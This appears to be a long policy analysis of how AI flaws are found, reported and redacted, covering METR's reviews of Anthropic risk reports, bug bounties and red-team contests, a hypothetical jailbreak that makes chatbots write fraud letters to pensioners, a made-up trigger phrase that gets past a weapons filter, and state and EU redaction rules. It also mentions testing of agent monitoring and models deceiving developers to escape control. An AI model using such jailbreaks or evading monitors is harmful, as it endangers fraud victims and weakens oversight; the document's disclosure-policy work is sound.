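This is a large change from the earlier terms. Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August risk report. Anthropic could still veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. They had begun under the old arrangement and expected different terms in future. McCandlish said the November assessment was also separate from the embedded team's work.

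| Work by METR staff | Developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redaction and veto | Detail about changes in scale and training |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Some context on the main model; no important cuts left unmentioned |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
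| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Redaction on limited grounds, without prior approval | No report identified as the team's by November 5 |

The new terms have therefore not been tested on a hard case. A good test would be another report on how fast Anthropic is speeding up. Information that could help rivals go faster is not among the grounds that CNA lists, although "such as" allows for others. If Anthropic kept to the three named grounds, METR could probably publish much of the kind of evidence missing from its November report, but little would change if Anthropic treated research methods as details of architecture. "Privileged information" could also become a broad category if the company routed sensitive discussions through its lawyers.

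Embedded evaluators also depend less on being invited to each project. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that before this arrangement, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. However, evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to adopt their views. METR could reduce that risk by rotating its staff or by having colleagues who aren't embedded at Anthropic review what the team writes.

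### Contracts and contests compared

Contracted evaluators get much deeper access than people who enter open contests. A contest entrant usually sees what a customer would see, or a simulation of it, which is enough to measure what an ordinary attacker can do. Testing whether a developer would notice its own agents misbehaving requires access to internal systems that no company could safely open to thousands of strangers. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found several new vulnerabilities.

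It is harder to say which arrangement is more independent. Contest entrants have no business relationship to protect, but the organizer chooses the questions, judges the answers and decides what to publish. METR is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need developers' fees. However, it relies on developers for access, which they can refuse next time. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this risk has not silenced it, but readers see only the reviews that developers allow to be published, so they can't be sure without knowing about any that were vetoed.

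Contests are usually easier to repeat than contracted evaluations, because many people attack the same target and the organizer can rerun their attacks on newer models. A contracted evaluator may have tested an early version that no longer exists, or relied on the judgment of a few experts. Majumdar and colleagues note that AI red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria, which makes two evaluators' results difficult to compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluation should disclose: the system tested, its tools and testing software, how the evaluators drew out its abilities, the resources they had, and how they checked the results. Evaluators can safely publish most of this even when they need to withhold the prompts and outputs.

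Contests also tend to give the public more raw evidence than contracts do, such as counts of successful attacks and sometimes the attacks themselves. Contracted evaluators can make better-informed judgments, but outsiders often cannot verify them. For redactions as large as those of November 2026, Anthropic could let a second evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, CAISI, see the same data under the same duty of secrecy and publish its own estimate. Comparing the two estimates would show readers how much depended on METR's interpretation, without Anthropic having to release the data to its competitors.

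## Researchers who find flaws without a contract

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, and many people do without a contract with its developer. They avoid the NDAs that bind bounty participants, but they have to work out for themselves whom to tell, whether they risk being sued, and when to publish.

Suppose a graduate student finds a jailbreak that makes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write convincing letters for defrauding pensioners. The same prompt works on a shopping assistant a retailer built on one of those models. She wants all four companies to fix the problem and would like to publish a paper about it.

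### Where the student can report it

OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks, so she would have to use a feedback form and expect no payment. Anthropic wants its bounty to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks, but it is looking for universal ones that get past its classifiers, so a prompt that produces only fraudulent letters would probably not qualify. Narrow jailbreaks can still have large consequences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

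Google sends reports about a model's content to channels outside its bounty program. It has argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible. The first argument holds for a user who gets a chatbot to swear at them, but not for the student's letters, whose victims may never have used Gemini.

The retailer may have no channel for reporting flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, another version of their study of 264 AI vendors, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for reporting channels on bounty platforms, the web, and the vendors' own sites, and in a standard file where websites list security contacts. They found that 40% of vendors ran a paid bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying, 8% gave only a contact address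 or similar channel, and the rest had no channel.

The researchers collected 168 policies and broke them into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages from these policies and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then classified the remaining 322.

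| Vendor's approach | Number of vendors | What the student could expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encourages AI reports | 9, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic | Clear rules, though they may exclude her jailbreak |
| Adds AI to its ordinary policy | 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia | A list of accepted flaws, with little explanation |
| Offers a separate channel | 8, including OpenAI and Cohere | Somewhere to send the report, but no reward |
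| Has a policy or contact that doesn't address AI | 115, including Samsung and Zoom | No way to know in advance |
| Refuses AI reports or has no channel | 103 | A refusal, or no one to contact |

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed flaws in its AI agent even though its policy did not mention such flaws. The study also ended in August 2025 and could not cover private bounties, so some vendors may be more open to these reports than they appear.

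The study's figures on scope come from few cases. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, 3 accepted them (27%), and of the 10 that mentioned model extraction, 9 accepted it (90%). A single vendor could change either figure by about ten points. For harmful output, the researchers counted ten vendors that accepted reports and twelve that did not, an acceptance rate of 45%, but they give 42% elsewhere in the paper. The large gap between jailbreaks and model extraction is probably real, but smaller differences may not be.

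Comparing the policies with 320 public incidents that involved vendors in the sample gives better evidence of a problem. About 41% of the incidents concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about these issues. The true proportion of such incidents may be lower, because most of the incidents came from news coverage, which favors visible failures over quiet security breaches, but it would have to be much lower to justify how few vendors accept such reports.

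Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors rejected AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven considered the behavior normal for the product, and five objected that researchers could not reproduce it reliably. The student can address the first and third objections by explaining who the letters would harm and reporting how often the prompt works, but she can't do much if the vendor considers fraudulent letters normal for its product.

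Another problem with her report to the retailer is that the weakness may lie in a model the retailer does not control. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use. Naming the model seems the better minimum because it doesn't depend on the retailer's staff understanding the report.

### Proposals for a shared system

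In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a way to handle cases like this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarize the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They call a flaw "transferable" if it tends to appear in similar systems from different developers, and warn that researchers often tell only one of the affected companies, or none.

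They want every finder to use a standard report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. For flaws in a model's output, the finder should also measure how often the bad output appears. The student could send much the same report to all three developers, and a developer that got several reports could compare them.

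They also want developers to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Each program should let people report anonymously and take part while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw, which a plain email address does not allow. Developers should promise not to take legal action unless they have evidence that a researcher broke the testing rules.

A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". The student would need to run her prompt hundreds of times to measure its success rate well, probably with a program. She could therefore violate the terms by collecting the evidence a developer needs. This seems to me the best argument for a safe harbor, because it doesn't depend on how likely a developer is to sue.

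Their most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to the model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies that need them. For sensitive flaws, it would also set a publication date and consider requests to extend it. The student could then deal with one organization instead of four companies that disagree about how long she should wait.

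Such a center would need considerable authority to work well. If one developer fixed the jailbreak in a week and another asked for six months, the center would have to decide whose users to favor. It would also hold a collection of working attacks, making it an attractive target for criminals. Neither problem is unique to AI. CERT/CC already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws that affect several vendors, so expanding an existing organization may be easier than starting a new one.

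The co-authors came from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, so the proposals have some support inside the companies that would have to change. Others came from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose reporting platforms Longpre and Appel recommend. The recommendation may be correct, but the two companies would profit from it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) published their own suggestions in September 2025. Professional Security reports that they outlined Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. They drew partly on AISI's experience as a judge in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest.

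Their advice is mostly about preparation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they want a developer to review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. The program should define success clearly, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. Jailbreaks usually get no CVE number, so an ID would let the student and a developer refer to the same jailbreak. It would help her with all four companies only if they used the same ID.

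The two agencies warned that sorting reports can be expensive and that running a program does not alone make a model safer. They left open how companies should coordinate on attacks that transfer between models, which is the student's main difficulty. They also asked how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model. The same jailbreak could be trivial in a shopping assistant and serious in software that sends letters automatically.

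### One report for several developers

Longpre and a partly different group then built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, and from June to August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The experts included nine people from AI developers and 14 academics, but most of the organizations were in North America and Europe.

Three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, including Anthropic's but not OpenAI's or Google's. Nine had some way to make a flaw public, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. But Longpre and colleagues found little sign that this coordination included rival developers, so the student should assume that a report to OpenAI won't reach other developers.

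One explanation is competition, since a developer that warns its rivals gives them free research and admits that its own model failed. The forms also make sharing difficult because they collect different information. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had 53. Most systems recorded only a model's name, or left the rest to free text. Developers told the researchers they also needed the version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter had used a website, another company's product or a direct connection to the model.

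FLARE-AI has an eight-step form. The student would use it roughly as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no, yes and no, so the later questions concern possible misuse instead of an actual incident.
2. She enters the affected models and, if she wishes, her contact details.
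3. Over the next several steps, she describes the flaw, who it could harm and how to reproduce it. She can rate the harm to one person separately from the harm to society, attach evidence, and state when and where she plans to publish.
4. In the last step she downloads the report, sends it to recipients that the tool suggests, or does both.

The reporting form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. This is a compromise between researchers, who told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage them, and developers, who wanted enough detail to act. The tool creates a machine-readable file that each recipient can convert to its own format. It does not store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of working attacks.

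The recipients don't all need the same information. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give developers the full technical details and incident databases only what is public. This tiered access is sensible, and the student should apply it herself when she writes the report, because incident databases don't need a working prompt and every copy she sends could leak.

FLARE-AI would save the student a lot of work, but it cannot make anyone fix the flaw. It passes on her publication plans but doesn't settle what happens if two developers object. CERT/CC, one of the possible recipients, could broker an agreement. Several recipients have committed to connecting to the tool, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They have tested it mainly by having security researchers report flaws they had already found.

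### What a safe harbor covers

The student has already run her prompt on four companies' systems, so she might reasonably ask whether any of them could sue her. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

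The company can't withdraw the promise afterward. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and says the two sides should look to common practice if they cannot agree. That is better than leaving the decision to the developer, but HackerOne doesn't say who would settle the dispute. "Support" is also vague and might mean anything from paying for a lawyer to writing a letter.

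The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the student would need separate promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the retailer. The retailer's promise would be especially uncertain, because the retailer controls the shopping assistant but perhaps not the model underneath. If the model's developer complained, she would have to rely on the retailer's offer of support.

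A safe harbor also doesn't bind police or prosecutors, although a company's statement that it authorized the testing might help the researcher's defense. It doesn't require the company to accept her report either. HackerOne explains that adopting a safe harbor does not change what a program covers, so a developer could protect jailbreak research and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks.

HackerOne's announcement and guide do not name any leading AI developer that has adopted the AI safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to opt in to the safe harbor. Programs that adopt it display a badge, so a researcher can check before testing. CyberScoop observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept "a tighter grip" on their security research programs.

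Some developers offer their own safe harbors. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the rest. OpenAI's safe harbor covers research on model issues, but as of November 2025 it applied only to research that followed the company's bounty policy. Among other things, that policy required researchers to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report.

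It is unclear how this rule applies to the student. OpenAI did not accept jailbreak reports through the bounty platform, so she would have used the separate form, and the policy had no release procedure for reports made that way. She might conclude that a jailbreak was not a "vulnerability" and that she could publish at once, or that she had to wait for permission from a team that had never received her report. OpenAI could clarify this by adding one sentence to the policy.

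### When the evidence is illegal to hold

A finder normally proves a flaw by saving the output. But if an image model produces child sexual abuse material, saving or sending the output may be a crime, even though the image is synthetic. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning a person can be guilty without intending harm. A company's safe harbor does not protect the finder here, because the company cannot authorize a crime.

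Few reporting systems prepare people for this. The FLARE-AI survey credited only one of the 12 with guidance, the AI Incident Database, which is a public collection of AI failures. Google's bounty did refer people to a separate process for reporting illegal content. Someone using an ordinary form could easily attach an image as evidence and so send illegal material to a company, a bounty platform and a public database at once.

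If a FLARE-AI user indicates that the flaw involves such material, the tool blocks the report and directs the user to specialist authorities. It also warns users who later choose a related category, such as harm to children. Developers had asked for several such checks, and child safety experts had warned that people might classify the problem in different ways.

The child safety experts also suggested using two separate reports. In one, the finder would report the evidence to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that body's guidance. The other, sent to FLARE-AI, would contain only the model's name and the fact that someone had flagged a risk. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text boxes from the FLARE-AI report, because a detailed description could itself amount to distributing illegal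 content.

I think the experts' version is better. Blocking the report keeps illegal material out of the system, but other developers and the public might never learn that the model had a problem. A report with two or three fixed fields would tell them that and contain nothing illegal. The developer might also need a conversation ID and a time to find the output in its own records, so the finder wouldn't have to send it. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model running on the finder's own computer, because the developer would have no record of the conversation.

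The finder has to leave the material out of this kind of report however useful it would be as proof, so no one needs to weigh uplift against public benefit. The finder also can't repeat the test to measure a success rate or confirm a fix, since that could produce more illegal material. Readers therefore have to rely on the developer or an authority for confirmation. A finder who suspects such a flaw should stop testing and get advice from one of the specialist bodies.

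### OpenAI as finder and as recipient

The student's fraudulent letters pose no such legal problem, so she can keep her evidence, but she must still decide when to publish. OpenAI faces the same decision when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explains how it handles those flaws. Under this policy, OpenAI has much more freedom than it gives people who report flaws to it.

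| | When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software | When someone finds a flaw in OpenAI's systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Private report to the vendor | Private report to OpenAI, with jailbreaks sent to a separate form |
| Publication date | No fixed deadline; usually after the vendor agrees | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days |
| Publishing without consent | Possible if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is unresponsive or slow to act, or the public interest requires it | No exception listed |
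| Telling others | OpenAI may inform CISA and similar bodies without the vendor's consent | No exception listed for the finder |
| Disagreement over severity | OpenAI may publish | OpenAI decides the severity for its bounty, and explains any downgrade |

The right-hand column comes from the bounty terms of November 2025, which were written for ordinary security flaws. The terms also require reports to be "unconditional", and OpenAI withdraws its safe harbor from anyone who uses threats to get a response. These rules are a reasonable defense against extortion, but a researcher who politely announces that she will publish in 90 days, as Project Zero does, might worry that OpenAI would treat the deadline as a threat.

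OpenAI has some good reasons for the difference. A security engineer reviews each of its outgoing reports for accuracy, while the reports it receives vary greatly in quality. It also has little reason to extort money from a software vendor, and it generally does not take part in bounty programs. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* argues against rigid deadlines because the company expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix.

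These reasons justify stricter checks on outside finders, but they don't justify barring them from publishing when a company doesn't respond. OpenAI reserves the right to go public when a vendor ignores a report or fails to act on it, and its own users would benefit if outsiders could do the same to OpenAI. The right to publish could be narrower for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because anyone can use a published prompt immediately.

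The outbound policy is also about software, and OpenAI does not mention jailbreaks in it. If OpenAI's staff learned from the student that her prompt also worked on Claude, they would have no clear instruction to tell Anthropic. In its policy on assigning CVE numbers, OpenAI promises to share incoming reports only within the company and with "relevant partners", but that policy excludes jailbreaks too. OpenAI could fill the gap by asking each finder for permission to forward their report to other affected developers.

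For now the student has to do this herself. She could send the full prompt to the three developers and the retailer on the same day, tell each that the others have it, and propose one date for publishing a general description. If two developers fixed the jailbreak and another never replied, she could still publish the type of attack, her success rates and the dates of her reports. She should keep the exact prompt private as long as it works on any of the four systems, and ask CERT/CC to contact the developer that has not replied.

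## Laws that say what may be redacted and why

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents and limits what they may redact. When OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, it could redact anything without giving a reason. A large developer that did the same today in a report required by California would probably be breaking the law. The EU instead has a voluntary code, under which a regulator receives the full documents and the public gets a summary at most.

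### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which may be part of a system card. The report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

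"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading human control.

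California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows developers to make redactions that are "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document and keep the redacted information for five years.

A developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This is sensible, because a detailed description can reveal the redacted information, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions in November. But the exception also lets a developer write almost nothing and claim that anything more would be dangerous.

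The clause permits redactions but does not require them. A developer could print a working jailbreak in its transparency report, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4 card, without violating the clause.

The footnotes in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 show how brief a notice can be, though Anthropic may not have published that report to comply with California's law. In one footnote, Anthropic cited intellectual property as the reason for a cut that METR considered only commercially sensitive. California's clause protects trade secrets, which don't necessarily include everything a company would rather keep from competitors, so Anthropic might have had to leave that passage in under that clause.

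### New York and Illinois

The three state laws share a "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their redaction clauses are almost identical, with the same permitted grounds, duty to explain redactions and five-year period for keeping the unredacted version. The clauses differ mainly in who outside the company can see that version.

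New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version was stricter in that it would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The developer would have had to keep the protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

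The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains neither provision. It allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to add reporting requirements. One example in the act is requiring developers to send the office their frameworks, but the act doesn't specify whether the frameworks would be redacted.

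Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor be able to read the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes to comply with it. The developer may insist that the auditor read it on company premises and take no copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

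The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the redaction clause. The auditor could therefore report that the developer had removed a passage without a valid reason. But the act requires the auditor to report only "material deviations", so a single doubtful redaction might go unmentioned.

The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copy to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reads this provision the same way. Officials can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. Oddly, the Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain one, perhaps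 during a lawsuit.

### The EU's code

Developers sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

A signatory gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. It also submits a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 extra business days if the signatory supplies an interim report. The signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

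The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't have to publish any for a model that counts as similarly safe to an existing one, or safer. They may leave out anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal "sensitive commercial information". The measure on public summaries doesn't require them to tell readers what they removed or why.

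| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents covered | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency report and audit report | Public summaries of framework and Model Report |
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same as California | Same as California | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
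| Duty to explain a cut | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same as California | Same as California | None in the measure on public summaries |
| Duty to keep the full version | Five years | Five years | Five years; for the audit report, as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Ten years after release for records of evaluations and safeguards |
| Who may see the full version | No outsider by right | No outsider by right, unless the new office makes a rule | The auditor | The AI Office |
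| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | None in the measures on these documents; the AI Office assesses compliance with the AI Act |

### One paragraph under four sets of rules

Suppose a large developer has drafted this paragraph about a new model:

> We trained our weapons filter on nine-round arguments between two older models. A tester got past the filter by typing "the heron left at noon" before each question. The phrase still works on the model we are releasing, which gave usable answers to 31 of the tester's 50 questions. Our framework allows no more than 5.

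The nine-round arguments are a trade secret, the sentence about the heron is a live jailbreak, and the 31 answers are an embarrassment. In California, the developer could publish this:

> We trained our weapons filter on [training method removed to protect a trade secret]. A tester got past the filter by [working attack removed to protect public safety]. The attack still works on the model we are releasing, which gave usable answers to 31 of the tester's 50 questions. Our framework allows no more than 5.

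The first redaction is lawful if the method is secret, but not if the developer described it at a conference last year. The second is easy to justify because anyone who read the sentence could type it.

Embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction, so the failure rate should not be redacted. The developer might argue that removing the 62% figure protects public safety, because publishing it would attract attackers to a model with a known weakness. But the developer chooses when to release the model and could fix the filter first, which makes this argument less convincing.

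The developer also has a strong motive to hide the number, because the number and the last sentence together show that the developer has broken its own framework. California can fine the developer up to $1 million for that violation alone.

New York and Illinois would allow the same two cuts and require the same explanations, but in Illinois the auditor could read the original paragraph. The act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the auditor should report the 31 answers as a deviation even if the developer had found an excuse to remove them. Because audits are annual, this report might come many months after the release.

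Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive the whole paragraph if it were in the Model Report, so European officials would know more than their American counterparts. In the public summary, the developer could leave out the heron to keep the filter effective and the nine-round arguments as commercial information. It might also try to remove the failure rate as commercial information, because customers who saw it might go elsewhere. "Sensitive commercial information" is a looser phrase than "trade secret", and the code asks only for "high-level descriptions" of results. The developer could probably write only that a tester had sometimes gotten past the filter, and European readers might not learn that a number was missing.

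### Leaving a finding out instead of redacting it

A developer in the United States could avoid most of the redaction rules in a similar way, because the three state laws require summaries of risk assessments, not the assessments themselves. If the developer replaced the whole paragraph with "Testing revealed some weaknesses in our weapons filter, which we are addressing," it would have redacted nothing. It would then have no redaction to explain, and arguably it would not have to keep anything under the redaction clause.

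The main safeguard against this is that all three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer would probably violate that ban if it called the filter reliable. But its vaguer sentence is true, and a court would have to decide whether "some weaknesses" was a misleading description of 31 failures in 50. Each law also excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had a milder version of this problem because it omitted some of the doubt expressed in the private version without showing that anything had been removed.

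Lawmakers could close much of this loophole by requiring success rates in the summaries. A developer that thought a rate was too dangerous to publish would then have to redact it openly and give a reason.

It is also unclear which individual red-team findings the state laws cover. California's law requires a developer to summarize the results of risk assessments it carries out under its own framework. A weapons test by the company's red team would probably count, but a jailbreak from a bounty might not, depending on how the developer wrote its framework. A finding that models will write fraudulent letters to pensioners would almost certainly fall outside the law, even if it applied to many developers' models.

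The transparency report must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it need not include their conclusions. If a developer vetoed a critical review, readers might still learn that the evaluator had taken part, and could then ask why no review had appeared.

State incident reports will not usually provide the missing information. A "critical safety incident" requires actual harm, except when a model deceives its developer to escape control, so finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions does not by itself count as one. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The states' reporting forms require a "short and plain statement", which need not include the prompt, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

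The EU code covers more of a finding. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, and show them to the AI Office on request. After a serious incident, they must also send the office an analysis of its causes, describing the model's harmful output, any safeguards that failed and the inputs used, which could include the actual jailbreak. The European Commission does not require this analysis in the first report, which is due within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The final report can come up to 60 days after the incident is resolved, so other developers could remain exposed for months unless the signatory or the office warned them sooner.

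These rules apply only to documents that developers write. They do not limit Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment, because METR published it, and they do not shorten the NDAs in private bug bounties.

### Who checks the stated reason

In California, nobody routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. The attorney general can sue over a document that doesn't comply, but can't tell from the document alone whether a passage marked "removed to protect a trade secret" really contained one. Members of the public can't sue for these penalties. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored the duty to explain its redactions would not be fined under this law.

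The duty to keep the full text for five years helps mainly after someone has become suspicious, since it should preserve the evidence until the attorney general asks for it in court. When the five years are over, the developer doesn't have to publish the redacted passage, even if the reason for redacting it no longer applies.

The suspicion would probably have to come from an employee. California law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and a contract cannot forbid them to do so. Illinois has a similar rule, but the RAISE Act does not. Both states protect only employees, which leaves out bounty participants and probably most contracted testers. That is unfortunate, because the person who found the heron jailbreak would be the first to notice if the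 developer described it as a trade secret.

Illinois's auditor is in a much better position to check redactions, but the developer decides what to redact from the auditor's report before the state sees it. If the auditor objected to a cut in the transparency report, the developer could cite the same ground to remove the objection. The Illinois General Assembly could prevent this by requiring auditors to give an opinion on every redaction and forbidding developers from removing those opinions. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows that an outside reader can give such an opinion in a few lines without revealing the redacted text.

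Officials at the AI Office can compare the full report with the public summary at any time. But the code doesn't require signatories to explain their removals to the public, so officials may have no stated reasons for the removals to evaluate, and readers have to trust that someone at the office has compared the two documents.

Developers in New York will already have to explain their redactions to the public. The state's new office could verify those explanations without another law, by using its rulemaking power to require unredacted copies of frameworks and transparency reports, which it would keep confidential. This would restore roughly what the state gave up when it amended the act.

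## Two redaction decisions in biology

The state laws allow a developer to cut a passage to protect public safety, but they don't specify how dangerous the passage must be. Biologists faced that question before AI developers did. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave details out of papers on bird flu, and in March 2012 it reversed itself. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a paper on the screening of DNA orders but held back some of the data and code, which other scientists can apply to see.

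### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu is very dangerous to people who catch it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Each had altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans. Until then, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

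The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government, reviewed both papers. NIH (2011) announced in December that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". The recommendations relayed by the editors of *Science*, and quoted by the science writer Carl Zimmer, also ruled out publishing the mutation data. The board had never given such advice before, according to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*.

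The board feared that someone could use the details to make an airborne strain. But people who monitor flu in birds and pigs might want the same details so they could look for the mutations in the wild and get earlier warning of a pandemic. An obvious compromise was to publish the conclusions and send the full papers to the people who needed them.

The United States had no system for sharing the redacted data, and its laws made it difficult to create one quickly. CTV News reported that export control laws apply to information withheld for security reasons and would have made it impossible to share that data. Redacting the papers would therefore have prevented the sharing that was supposed to make redaction acceptable.

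### What had changed by March

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, where participants discussed unpublished data and the researchers clarified their results. At an open meeting that month, Fouchier said his virus spread less easily and caused less disease than early press reports had suggested, according to MDedge. CIDRAP News reported in *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* that his revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, had not killed any ferrets either.

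The board met again on March 29 and 30. It read the revised papers, talked to both researchers, and considered new, non-public information about the virus in the field. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. For Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some of the science. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

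The majority thought nobody could misuse the papers in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. The new field information had also persuaded them that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. They worried, too, that other countries might become less willing to share useful health information if the United States seemed to be hiding its own.

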